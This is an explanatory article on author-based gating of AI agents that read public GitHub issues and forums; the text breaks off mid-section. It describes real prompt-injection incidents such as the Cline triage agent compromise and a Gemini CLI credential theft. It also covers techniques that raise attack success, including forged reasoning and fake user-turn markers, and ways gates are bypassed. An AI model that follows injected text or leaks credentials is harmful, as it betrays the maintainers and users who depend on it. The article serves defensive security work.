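# Author-Reputation Gating for AI Agents That Read Open Community Content

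## What is author gating, and what is it meant to stop?

Author-reputation gating is a security measure for AI agents that read text written by the public. An agent here is a program built on a language model that reads material and acts through tools, for instance by editing files or posting comments. An author gate admits or excludes text, or requests to run the agent, based on who wrote the text or made the request, regardless of the wording. Developers use these gates because hostile text can redirect an agent, and nobody has found a reliable way to prevent that inside the model.

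The best-documented setting is the public code repository on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request), comment on one, or propose a change to the code in a pull request. Microsoft describes a usual arrangement in which an event such as a new pull request starts the agent, which receives the title, description, comments and proposed changes and then posts a review. In more advanced set-ups, the same agent also modifies files and commits code. Other agents do triage. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, starts with an agent that labels each new issue and routes it to the right place. These agents run on the same systems that test and publish the project's software, where they can often reach passwords and access tokens. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*,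 counted more than 10,000 public workflows (automated jobs on GitHub) that use one such agent, Anthropic's Claude Code action.

In a repository, a few authors are owners, members or collaborators, and some of those have write access, which is permission to change the code. Trust that comes from a position someone granted is role-based. On an open forum, where an agent might summarise a thread or answer a question from it, hardly any poster holds a role. At most, an author has a score that the site computes from votes, account age or accepted answers, so a gate on a forum has to rely on score-based trust. Published incidents come overwhelmingly from repositories. For forums, the nearest evidence is experiments in which agents read web pages.

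### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it, written to make the agent follow it instead of doing its task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does.

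In the older attack named in that title, a visitor types a database command into a web form, and a poorly written application runs it. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. But a language model receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's text as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and predicts the next token from all of them. David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as the database attack was.

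Developers label the parts of the sequence with special tags, which mark some text as the user's, some as the model's own reasoning and some as the output of a tool, such as a fetched web page, which the model should use but never obey. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on those tags. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, so that the classifier could learn only what the tag changed. Then they ran it on a conversation that was entirely inside user tags. Style outweighed the tags, and passages written like the model's reasoning still scored 85% as the model's own reasoning, the same as with correct tags.

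The same authors tested this on agents built on OpenAI models of 2025. They asked the agents to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to upload a file of secrets. A plain fake command worked 0–2% of the time, except on one small model, where it worked 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning in the model's own style raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on every model. Rewording such forgeries to remove the style but keep the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

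It is less clear whether the weakness is permanent. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that map instructions and data into the same vector space without enforcing a separation, which includes current transformers. The proof does not rule out perfect prevention in a different architecture, or set a lower limit on how rare successful attacks could become. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the separation of instructions and data as an open research problem and its formal definition as unsettled.

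Attacks succeed less often against newer models. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimates that an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 40.7% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and 21.7% against Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026). If the attempts were independent, the lower figure would imply a success rate of about 0.25% per attempt and a 91% chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Still, anyone can open an issue, so a low success rate per message offers little protection.

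### An agent with no gate: Cline

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a triage agent, built on the Claude Code action, to respond to new issues. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explains that the action runs by default only for people with write access. Cline's configuration turned this restriction off, so anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. Anthropic's example workflow for issue triage contained the same setting, since a triage agent limited to people with write access would have few issues to handle.

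The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan in *Clinejection*, found that the missing gate was the first of several design errors that together could let a stranger's issue lead to a malicious update on developers' machines. The workflow copied the issue's title into the agent's prompt, and the agent had permission to run arbitrary commands. In tests on a copy of the repository with Claude Opus 4.5, the agent followed instructions in the title every time. The triage job held few valuable secrets, but it shared a storage cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test version, so an attacker who controlled the triage job could tamper with files that the nightly job would load. The nightly job's publishing tokens could also publish the production version, because the extension marketplaces tie a token to the publisher and not to a single product.

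Khan reported the flaw privately to Cline on 1 January 2026, tried three more times to reach the company, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the triage workflow that day. Two days later, it told Khan that it had revoked every publishing token and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. On 17 February, someone published version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool without authorisation. In a correction that adnanthekhan reproduces, Cline admitted that it had deleted the wrong token on 9 February and left the exposed one active.

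The damage was mild, though the attacker could have shipped something far worse. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), the release only added a step that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated and legitimate program. It stayed up for about eight hours and did not affect Cline's editor extensions.

How the attacker got the token remains unproven. Khan noticed odd failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February that were consistent with cache tampering, and on 10 February he received an anonymous email from someone claiming to hold working Cline credentials. The disclosure says only that the publisher was "presumably" someone who had exploited the same flaw, and neither the advisory nor Cline's quoted messages explain the theft. The attacker most likely got in through the triage agent. Khan recommended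 three repairs, none of them an author gate: fewer tools for the agent, no shared cache for release jobs, and separate credentials for test versions. Any one of them would have broken the attack chain.

### Workflows that never checked the commenter

Four days after the Cline release, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw began attacking public repositories. It described itself as an autonomous security agent running on a Claude model. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) documents attacks on at least seven projects by 2 March. One of them, Akri, had a workflow that any GitHub user could start by typing a command in a comment, because it didn't check who the commenter was. The workflow then ran a script that the attacker had written and included in the pull request. Datadog, a monitoring company, had the same gap in one workflow and closed it the same day by restricting the command to members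 and owners. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory for the Open Source Security Foundation, listed missing authorisation checks among the weaknesses under attack and advised projects to run workflows only on contributions from trusted collaborators.

The campaign is weaker evidence about agents than its name suggests, because the workflows it compromised ran ordinary scripts with no language model. The bot also tried prompt injection against an AI code reviewer at one project and a triage agent at Datadog. No author check blocked these attempts, but both agents recognised them and refused. The bot could reach the code reviewer because its project had used the same setting as Cline. A missing author check therefore did harm whether or not a model was involved. Agents do not always refuse prompt injection, however. In a later demonstration,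 described in *GitLost*, Levi got an agent on GitHub's own Agentic Workflows service to leak data from an organisation's private repositories by posting an issue in a public one.

### Trigger gates and content gates

An author gate can control either who may start the agent (a trigger gate) or whose text the agent may read once it is running (a content gate). People who set up a trigger gate can easily believe they also have a content gate.

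Suppose a stranger reports a bug, forty other strangers comment on it, and a maintainer then calls the agent into the thread to propose a fix. The trigger gate lets the run begin because the maintainer has write access. The agent then fetches the thread, and if one of the forty comments contains an injection, it reaches the model even though its author could never have started the agent. A content gate prevents this by removing the strangers' comments before the model receives the thread, but those may include the one comment that correctly diagnosed the bug.

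A content gate alone also leaves a gap, because strangers can start as many runs as they like and spend the project's computing budget, even if the agent never reads anything they wrote. GitHub provides both kinds of gate for its agentic workflows. By default, only people with an admin, maintainer or write role can trigger a workflow, and a separate filter screens what the agent reads.

A trigger gate would have kept a stranger's issue from starting Cline's agent, but it would not have protected the agent when a maintainer asked it to work through the backlog of old issues. A trigger gate does little on an open forum, because the person who starts the agent is usually its owner and nearly everything the agent reads comes from strangers. Only a content gate helps there, and it must be based on scores alone.

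### What the defender hopes for, and how it can fail

Author gating is meant to reduce the number of people who can attack an agent. Without a gate, anyone with an account can try as often as they like, whereas a gate requires the attacker to be a trusted author or pass for one. Gating also moves the decision out of the model and into ordinary code that compares an account with a list or a threshold, so clever phrasing can't affect the result. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, by the GitHub developers who built the content filter, argues that screening for suspicious wording becomes a cat-and-mouse game, because attackers rephrase, split a message across several fields or bury it in harmless text.

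David C recommends putting more effort into limiting what the agent can do than into keeping hostile text away from it. He cites a rule from the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An author gate addresses the same mismatch by leaving the agent's privileges unchanged and excluding text from parties who lack them. The two approaches work well enough together, but a project that uses only the gate depends on it to admit the right people, and it can fail to do so in four ways.

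The check itself may be flawed. RyotaK found that the Claude Code action's test for write access accepted any GitHub App, a kind of automated account that anyone can create. Anthropic fixed this in January 2026. A second danger is account takeover, in which someone steals a trusted person's password, session or token and writes under that person's name. GitHub Next concedes that its filter would still mark comments from a maintainer's hijacked account as approved. A third is the Sybil attack, in which one party runs many accounts that appear to be different people and uses them to vouch for one another. A fourth is reputation farming, in which someone builds a good record to use the trust later, for harm or for gain, as the contributor behind the backdoor in the xz compression library did.

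Better code can repair a flawed check but does little against the other three, because in those cases the gate reads the account's standing correctly, but that standing is misleading. A community's exposure depends on how authors earn trust there. Fake accounts gain little where a maintainer has to grant each role by hand and much more on a forum where a few dozen votes make an author trusted, while a stolen account works in both places.

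## How do existing gates decide whom an agent listens to?

The most elaborate publicly documented gate is integrity filtering, a content gate in GitHub's Agentic Workflows service. Each issue, comment, pull request and commit gets an integrity level based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has since endorsed it. The filter removes every item below a minimum level set by the workflow's author. Most other gates check only one thing, usually whether a person has write access or appears on a list.

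### Author categories on GitHub

GitHub labels every issue, pull request and comment with the author's relationship to the repository, and the filter starts from that label. The middle column below gives GitHub's definitions, in which "commit" means to add a recorded change to the code. The last column gives each category's level.

| Author category | Definition | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Owns the repository | approved |
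| Member | Belongs to the organisation that owns the repository | approved |
| Collaborator | Has an invitation to collaborate on the repository | approved |
| Contributor | Has committed to the repository before | unapproved |
| First-time contributor | Has not committed to the repository before | unapproved |
| First-timer | Has not committed to anything on GitHub before | none |
| None | Has no association with the repository | none |

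These categories only approximate write access. A member belongs to the organisation that owns the repository, but the definition doesn't require them to have permission to change it.

The definitions also overlap. Someone who has never committed to a project fits both "first-time contributor" and "none", which earn different levels, and the definitions don't settle which one applies to a person who only opens an issue. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) reproduces the one published record at hand, the data GitHub returned for an outsider's issue, and the category in it is "none". If that is typical, people who report bugs but write no code are at the bottom of the ordinary scale.

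### The five integrity levels

From highest to lowest, the levels are merged, approved, unapproved, none and blocked.

The top level, "merged", covers merged pull requests and every commit in the default branch (the project's main line of code), whoever wrote them. A stranger's patch therefore reaches this level once a maintainer merges it.

Approved content includes anything from owners, members, collaborators and trusted bots such as Dependabot (GitHub's tool for proposing updates to the outside packages a project uses). It also includes everything in a private repository and pull requests from a branch inside a public repository. Outsiders normally work from a fork, their own copy of the project, because creating a branch in the original requires write access.

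Unapproved holds the two contributor categories, and none holds everybody else. Blocked is for accounts that the project has banned by name.

The workflow's author picks a minimum from the top four levels, and the agent receives items at that level or above. If the author doesn't pick one, GitHub applies approved in a public repository and no filter in a private or internal one. GitHub recommends merged or approved for agents that change code and unapproved for triage. For jobs that have to see everything, such as spam detection, it recommends none and says the workflow should make no direct changes on the site. At that setting, safety depends on limiting what the agent can do, which is where David C wanted developers to put most of their effort.

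### Exceptions and their order

Maintainers can move individual authors or items up or down the scale. The filter works out an item's base level from the author's category, the item's merge status and the repository's visibility, and then applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the author is on the blocked list, the item is blocked, and nothing can promote it.
2. If the item carries a refusal label (a project might use "needs-security-review"), it drops to none.
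3. If the author is on the trusted list, the item rises to approved, or stays at merged if it was already there.
4. If the item carries an approval label, it rises in the same way.
5. Otherwise it keeps its base level.

A company's security team can extend all four lists across many repositories at once by setting shared variables.

A project can also switch on emoji reactions. With the default settings, a thumbs-up or heart from someone at approved level or above promotes an item to approved, and a thumbs-down or "confused" face lowers it to none. In GitHub Next's order of precedence, an endorsing reaction comes after the trusted list and approval labels. A disapproving reaction overrides all three, and the blocked list overrides everything. That order omits refusal labels and the five rules above omit reactions, so neither specifies what happens to an item with both a refusal label and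 a maintainer's thumbs-up. GitHub says generally that refusal always overrides promotion, which suggests that the agent would not see the item.

Labels attach only to issues and pull requests, so maintainers need reactions to approve individual comments. Without reactions, a maintainer who wants the agent to read one good comment from a stranger has to add the stranger to the trusted list, which also admits everything else that person writes.

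### One thread at four settings

Suppose a newcomer reports a bug in a public repository, and an agent looking into it requests the report, three comments beneath it, a related pull request from Dependabot, and a second issue on the same bug. A blocked user wrote the second issue, and someone gave it an approval label. The project has reactions turned on, and the newcomer's category is "none", as in Classmethod's record.

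| Item | Level | Minimum: merged | Minimum: approved (default) | Minimum: unapproved | Minimum: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer's comment | approved | hidden | visible | visible | visible |
| Newcomer's bug report | none | hidden | hidden | hidden | visible |
| Past contributor's comment | unapproved | hidden | hidden | visible | visible |
| Stranger's comment with a maintainer's thumbs-up | approved | hidden | visible | visible | visible |
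| Dependabot's open pull request | approved | hidden | visible | visible | visible |
| Blocked user's issue with an approval label | blocked | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden |

At the default setting, the agent reads the maintainer's reply but not the report it answers. Lowering the minimum to unapproved, the level GitHub suggests for triage, adds the past contributor's comment but still leaves out the report. The report would pass at this level only if GitHub had classed the newcomer as a first-time contributor. Otherwise, a maintainer can let it through by adding an approval label, which takes time. At merged, the agent reads nothing from this thread until someone merges Dependabot's pull request. That setting makes sense for an agent that refactors accepted code and doesn't need to read discussions.

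The agent receives a shorter list, and the filter logs the author, the author's category, the tool call and the reason for each removal. GitHub Next suggests starting with a minimum of "approved", then reading those logs and adjusting it if the agent is missing something it needs.

### Where the filter sits

Agents usually reach GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. In Agentic Workflows, a gateway sits between the agent and those tools. When the agent requests a list of issues, the gateway fetches the list, determines each item's level, removes those below the required level and passes on the rest, so the removed text never enters the model's input.

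Many workflows also run setup steps before the agent starts, such as a script that downloads a thread and saves it to a file. A separate proxy filters the calls these scripts make through `gh`, GitHub's command-line program. According to GitHub, the proxy applies the minimum level and the limits on which repositories the workflow may read, but not the blocked list, the trusted list, approval labels or refusal labels. The workflow resolves those only after the proxy has started.

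In the example above, a setup script running with the minimum at none could therefore download the blocked user's issue. If the script saved the text where the agent later reads it, the agent would see it despite the ban. Conversely, with the minimum at approved, the script would miss an outside contractor's comments even if the project had put the contractor on its trusted list. A workflow's author can also switch off the proxy, which leaves the setup steps unfiltered while the gateway still filters the agent's own requests.

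### The information-flow rules underneath

The levels rest on an older security model called decentralised information flow control, which gives every item and every agent two sets of tags. Secrecy tags show where data came from, for example a particular private repository. Integrity tags show how far to trust it. Write S(x) for the secrecy tags of x and I(x) for its integrity tags, where the agent's integrity tags are the minimum that its owner set. GitHub Next states two rules, which in this notation are:

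- **Reading:** the agent may read an item if S(item) ⊆ S(agent) and I(item) ⊇ I(agent).
- **Writing:** the agent may write to a target if S(target) ⊇ S(agent) and I(target) ⊆ I(agent).

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in or equal to", and ⊇ means the reverse.

A ranking becomes a set of tags if each level also carries the tags of the levels below it. An agent whose minimum level is approved has the integrity tags {unapproved, approved}. It can read a merged commit, because the commit's tags, {unapproved, approved, merged}, include both of the agent's. It can't read a past contributor's comment, which carries only {unapproved}. The writing rule stops the agent from writing to targets above its own level, such as one tagged merged, because lower-level material may have influenced what it writes.

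A guard and a reference monitor divide the work. The guard is written for one data source, in this case GitHub, and attaches tags based on that source's categories. The monitor compares the sets of tags, regardless of what the tags mean. To add another source, such as the issue tracker Jira, developers write a new guard and leave the monitor unchanged. They could add a forum with a guard that turned vote counts or account age into tags, although the quality of the results would depend on how reliable those measures are.

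GitHub currently enforces only the integrity half of the model. The system tracks secrecy tags but does not yet use them to block anything, and GitHub Next acknowledges that integrity filtering cannot prevent leaks between repositories. Levi demonstrated such a leak, in which an agent disclosed private data after reading a public issue.

### Lockdown mode

GitHub also offers a coarser content gate, called lockdown mode, in its MCP server, which lets various AI tools read and change GitHub data. Lockdown mode checks whether the content's author has push (write) access. It has no intermediate levels, and the documentation describes no labels or reactions for making exceptions. It affects only public repositories, and users have to turn it on.

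According to GitHub, a request for a single issue or pull request returns an error if the author lacks push access. A request for comments, reviews or sub-issues succeeds but leaves out entries by authors without that access. The same release added a cleaning step, on by default, that strips invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues and pull requests, regardless of who wrote them.

Agentic Workflows can also use lockdown mode. GitHub lists the jobs for which it considers it safe to turn the mode off, provided the workflow has suitable controls of its own. These jobs, most of which consist of reading what the public wrote, include triage, planning, spam detection, public dashboards, and commands that check a user's permissions before acting.

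Classmethod tried lockdown mode in August 2026 on two issues in GitHub's own repository for the MCP server. The server returned an error for an issue from an outsider, as intended, but also for one from someone who appeared to have push access. To check an author's permission, the server has to query GitHub. Classmethod guesses that GitHub rejected the query because the tester was not a collaborator on the project, and the error message supports this. Failing this way is safe, but it means that lockdown mode suits people who maintain a repository and is close to useless for a developer whose agent reads other people's projects.

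### The checks in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's Claude Code action and OpenAI's Codex action, which run the companies' coding agents in GitHub workflows, both use trigger gates. By default, only users with write access can trigger them, but a project can allow others.

Anthropic describes its controls in *Security*, a document that accompanies the action. Bots cannot start the agent unless the project allows them, and the action does not check an allowed bot's permissions. Anthropic therefore advises against allowing all bots, which on a public repository could let anyone's app start the agent. Another setting admits people without write access, either named users or everyone. This setting left Cline's triage agent open to any GitHub user. Anthropic marks it as risky and recommends it only for jobs with very narrow permissions, such as labelling issues. When a project uses it, the action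 tries to remove secrets from the environment of any program the agent starts.

The Claude Code action also has an optional content gate. A project can list the users whose comments reach the model, or list users to exclude, and a user on both lists is excluded. A list of permitted commenters would keep the forty strangers' comments in the earlier example from reaching the model.

The gate also depends on which version of the component a project installs. Anthropic publishes a lower-level version, the base action, which runs the same agent without checking who started it.

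OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* describes a similar default. A project can list additional users and turn on a setting, off by default, that lets bot accounts skip the write-access check. A later option for naming individual bots does not accept an asterisk as a wildcard for everyone. OpenAI's *Security* urges caution with any of these settings. It also notes that a trusted person may start the agent on a stranger's text, for instance by labelling an outsider's issue. Safety then depends on how carefully that person read the issue. The inputs OpenAI listed for the action in 2025 included no filter on whose text Codex reads.

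Some projects write their own check into the workflow file. OpenWrt, which makes router software, has a workflow called *claude code review* that starts Claude when someone types a command in a pull request comment. According to a note in the file, the rule admits users with write access, but the condition beneath it tests for the owner, member and collaborator categories. The two groups are nearly the same but are defined differently.

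### Vouch: a list of people

Vouch replaces the permission check with a list that maintainers keep by hand. Mitchell Hashimoto, who leads the Ghostty terminal project, released it in February 2026 to deal with a different problem, the flood of plausible but poor pull requests made with AI tools. He argues in *Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026) that the effort of making a contribution used to filter out careless ones, and that projects now need an explicit record of whom they trust.

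Vouch keeps its record in a plain text file with one username per line. A minus sign in front of a name marks the person as denounced, and the maintainer can add a reason. Anyone not in the file is unknown. When someone opens an issue or a pull request, Vouch looks up the author and can close the submission automatically if the author is unknown or denounced. Bots and collaborators with write access pass without a lookup. A project can instead admit unknown people and turn away only the denounced, which makes the file a blocklist.

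It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* reports that only people with write access can vouch, so a vouched user cannot bring in others. The tool's defaults also accept vouches from people with GitHub's triage role, who manage issues. mitchellh later added an optional separate list of people who may vouch regardless of their GitHub permissions.

Projects can read one another's lists, so that someone vouched for in one project counts as vouched for in another. This spares good contributors from introducing themselves in each one. But a project also inherits the mistakes of every project whose list it imports, and their standards may differ a great deal. Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, quotes Hashimoto's view that each project should decide for itself who qualifies and how. In Hashimoto's own projects, people can qualify by introducing themselves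 in an issue and describing what they'd like to work on.

That bar is reasonable for letting someone submit a patch that a human will review, but low for letting them put text in front of an agent that holds credentials. Automatically closing an issue leaves its text on the site, where an agent can still fetch it. To build a trigger gate, a project can run Vouch's user check before the agent starts and stop the workflow if the person isn't on the list. A content gate would need extra code to look up the author of every comment.

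### Scores and account age

Gates based on scores are much rarer. In *Show HN*, the developer rosslazer describes one attempt that builds directly on Vouch. The program collects the Vouch files it finds across GitHub and scores each user, giving more weight to vouches from projects with many stars (the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like). The developer planned to let Vouch approve contributors automatically based on these scores, so a maintainer's personal judgment would become one input to a score used by people who don't know that maintainer.

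The clearest numerical thresholds come from registries of agent skills, which are packages of instructions and files that an agent loads to learn a task. ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent, lets anyone upload skills, but its early documentation required a GitHub account at least one week old. ClawHub said this would slow abuse without blocking legitimate contributors. The registry also automatically hid any skill that more than three users had reported. By April 2026, a user's publishing guide on ClawHub listed an error message for accounts younger than 14 days. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, which contains the registry's June 2026 rules, describes reports, temporary holds and bans but mentions no minimum account age, so it is unclear whether the limit still applies. Another registry, SkillsMP, takes skills from GitHub repositories with at least two stars, according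 to *Capstone*, a lesson from an online course on building skills.

These thresholds determine who may publish, and the result is the same for every agent that installs skills from the registry, whatever its permissions. They are also very low, since anyone who plans ahead can easily wait two weeks or get two stars. No forum appears to have published a comparable rule for the agents that read it.

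### How common are gates?

The best figures come from Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. Actions are the reusable components that workflows call, and only 21 of the 1,033 AI-assisted actions the researchers examined (2%) offered an explicit check on who was calling.

The researchers took most of the actions from the AI-assisted category of GitHub's marketplace and added eight from keyword searches. A language model then read each action's settings, documentation and code, and recorded any allow-list, write-access test or similar control. The researchers checked a random sample of 100 records against their own reading and agreed with the model on 95.9% of the entries.

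The 2% figure makes gates look rarer than they are in practice. The marketplace category includes 1,033 actions, but 301 of them don't use a language model. Even if all 21 checks belonged to the other 732, the share would rise only to 2.9%. The model was also told to leave an entry blank when the evidence was uncertain, which would lower the count. More importantly, a few actions account for much of the use. Wang and colleagues collected 13,392 workflows that call an AI-assisted action. The Claude Code action appears in 5,212 of them and the Codex action in 492, and both have a check that is on by default.

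The second count measured how often a gate blocks a risky path in a workflow. The researchers built a program that reads workflow files without running them and traces text that an outsider controls, such as an issue's title or a comment. It flags a workflow if that text can reach the prompt of an agent with tools, or of a model whose answer feeds a command that changes something. The program found 881 such workflows when it ignored gates. In 362 of them (41%), a gate kept outsiders from reaching the model, which left 519. The researchers reviewed those 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable. They report no similar review of the 362, so that number depends on how well the program recognises a working gate.

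Of the 362, 306 were protected only by a check built into the action, 27 only by a condition the project wrote, and 29 by both. Few maintainers add their own gate, so whether a workflow has a gate depends largely on the defaults of the action it uses. Wang and colleagues' counts for individual actions are consistent with this.

| Action | Built-in caller check | Workflows using it | Confirmed exploitable | Share |
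|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code action | yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Codex action | yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Claude Code base action | no | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| Google's Gemini CLI action | no | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| GitHub's AI inference action | no | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

The comparison between Anthropic's two actions is the most informative, because they run the same agent and the exploitable share is about 35 times higher for the one without the check. Some of that difference must come from how people use them. Developers who choose the base action assemble more of the workflow themselves, and may be more likely to paste an issue's text straight into the prompt. Copying accounts for much of the figure for GitHub's inference action, which sends one request to a model and returns the answer. One of GitHub's starter templates used this action to summarise each new issue. An early version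 of the template inserted the model's answer into a shell command unsafely, and 93 of the workflows that the program flagged were copied from that version.

A default also protects only the projects that keep it. An issue-labelling workflow in OpenAI's own Codex repository opened the Codex action to every user, much as Cline had done with Anthropic's action.

This study is almost entirely about trigger gates. The program cannot trace text that an agent fetches for itself during a run, because that text doesn't appear in the workflow file. The 41% therefore doesn't measure how many agents filter what they read. Wang and colleagues also gave no credit for prompts that tell the agent to ignore injected instructions, reasoning that the model has to interpret that warning together with the hostile text.

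## Can the model apply the rule itself?

A filter removes a stranger's text before the model receives it. The alternative is to leave the text in, label it with its source and tell the model which sources to listen to. Wang and colleagues did not count such warnings as gates, and other experiments mostly support that decision. Labels make attacks succeed less often, and some recent models resist simple attacks almost completely, but attackers who adapt their text have still succeeded.

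A label is attractive because the agent could use information from strangers. GitHub's filter, at its default setting, hides the newcomer's bug report in the earlier example until a maintainer approves it. With a label, the agent could read the report immediately, use the error message and the steps that reproduce the crash, and ignore an instruction to post the project's access tokens.

The model can apply the rule itself only if the label giving a text's source is true and the model acts on it. An attacker can forge a label by writing text that resembles one. Developers can prevent this by passing the source to the model through a channel that text cannot imitate. Even then, the model may receive a true label and still follow a stranger's instructions.

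### Hijacked despite a warning

In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on real projects. They examined 112,568 GitHub workflows and found 4,174 that an outsider could hijack, for example to steal credentials. Their program looks for a route from outsider-controlled text to an agent, then runs the workflow in a private copy with fake secrets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the attack and revises it after each failure. An attempted theft counts as successful only if the fake secret appears somewhere an outsider could read it.

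The total is about eight times the 496 workflows that Wang and colleagues confirmed as exploitable. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Fendley and colleagues also consider attacks in which a maintainer starts the agent on a stranger's text. A trigger gate does not stop those attacks.

One of the hijacked workflows belonged to Google's official action for its Gemini CLI agent. It placed the stranger's comment under a heading for user input, with a warning that the section was untrusted, and limited the agent to a short list of commands, such as those for reading and searching files. The attacker wrote what looked like an ordinary bug report, requesting diagnostic information without mentioning secrets. The permitted commands were enough to read the credentials held by the agent's parent process. Google has since fixed the flaw. The warning probably failed because an agent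 that handles bug reports has to act on them to some extent, and collecting diagnostics looks like part of the job.

Six of the nine GitHub cases that Fendley and colleagues describe individually had a defence of this kind in the prompt. The newest models in those six were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex 5.3. In a smaller controlled test, the researchers attacked two actions that had such warnings and ran on Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5 models. The attack needed an average of 1.0 to 1.7 rounds to get past the warning and the model's own caution, and 2.3 to 6.0 rounds to also get past the restrictions in code. It needed 2.3 rounds against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an action with no warning. This hints that the choice of model may matter more than the warning, but there were only three trials per combination.

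These experiments varied the attacker's tools but kept the warnings the same. They show that a true label can fail against a persistent attacker, but they don't measure how many attacks the label stops or how later models would perform.

### Which text models already trust

Models also treat some text as more authoritative even when it has no label. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Where You Inject Matters* by putting the same malicious instruction in different places. They built 30 long tasks in coding, general tool use and workplace applications such as Slack and Jira, and combined them with 24 malicious goals. They counted only the runs where the agent had read the instruction.

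An agent running GPT-5.4 obeyed an instruction in a README or to-do file 2.6 times as often as the same instruction in a code or data file. It obeyed an instruction to make a secret list of all the project's files 86% of the time when the instruction was in the README and 19% when it was in a code file. It never obeyed an instruction to delete a system file, wherever the instruction was placed.

The model is responding to the kind of file, regardless of who wrote it. This looks sensible in a repository, where people with write access normally approve the README, but a stranger's pull request can rewrite the README too. The coding tasks also began by telling the agent to look through the project's documentation, which may have exaggerated the effect. Susceptibility also differs between models. In the tool-use tasks, GPT-4o was most susceptible to web pages, local files and reviews, and Gemini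 3.1 Pro to shared documents and calendar entries. Maintainers who switch models may therefore change whose content their agent follows without realizing it.

Overall rates differed even more. The table gives the share of instructions obeyed, among those the agent read.

| Model | Coding | Workplace applications | General tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
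| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |

The models in the top three rows are the best evidence that a model can apply the rule itself. Recency alone does not explain their results, since Grok 4.6 came out a month after Claude Opus 5. The attack used the same fixed text for every model.

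### Forged labels

Adapting an attack's text can make it much more likely to succeed. Guo and colleagues trained a small model to write attacks on GPT-4o, then tried its attacks on GPT-5.4 in the tool-use tasks without further training. These attacks succeeded in 33.3% of 30 test cases, while three standard attack templates failed every time.

The attack text they print opens with a forged marker for a user's turn. It presents the malicious goal as an extra step and then repeats the user's real task, so the whole passage reads like a message from the user. The experiment did not test the marker and the wording separately, but the result fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge who is speaking more by style than by tags. Developers can strip forged markers from incoming text but can't easily strip a style. Guo and colleagues report no such attack on GPT-5.6 or the two Claude models,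 so the near-zero rates in the table may not hold against an attacker who adapts.

### True labels that the model only partly follows

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, studied labels that nobody had forged. They wrote 450 tasks in which an agent must choose its next action under a policy stating which sources may decide the matter. To each they added one statement, marked either as trusted and current or as untrusted and external. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference in the action came from the label.

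Switching the added statement's label between trusted and untrusted changed the action in 5.4% of cases when the statement conflicted with the right answer, and in 1.7% when it supported the right answer. Across five open-weight models, the agents got 6.7% of choices wrong with no added statement, 12.2% with a conflicting statement marked trusted, and 9.5% with the same statement marked untrusted. Correctly marking the statement untrusted therefore removed about half of the errors it added.

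The policy also helped, but not quite as intended, because it made the models more accurate in general and barely changed how differently they treated trusted and untrusted statements. Without it, errors from untrusted statements rose from 9.5% to 14.9%, and errors from trusted ones rose from 12.2% to 15.9%. Its effect also varied widely, from a drop of 18 points in Mistral's error rate to no clear change in DeepSeek's. Liao and colleagues designed the tasks to mix good and bad evidence, and the models were small or mid-sized, so the percentages don't predict error rates in deployed agents. They do show that a model can read a correct label, respond to it in the right direction and still give the untrusted text some weight.

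### When the stranger's facts are the attack

The case for labels assumes that an agent can safely take facts from people whose instructions it ignores. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested attacks that contain no instructions. They asked an agent to choose between two software packages, each described by its own publisher. One publisher falsely stated that the rival package was no longer under development.

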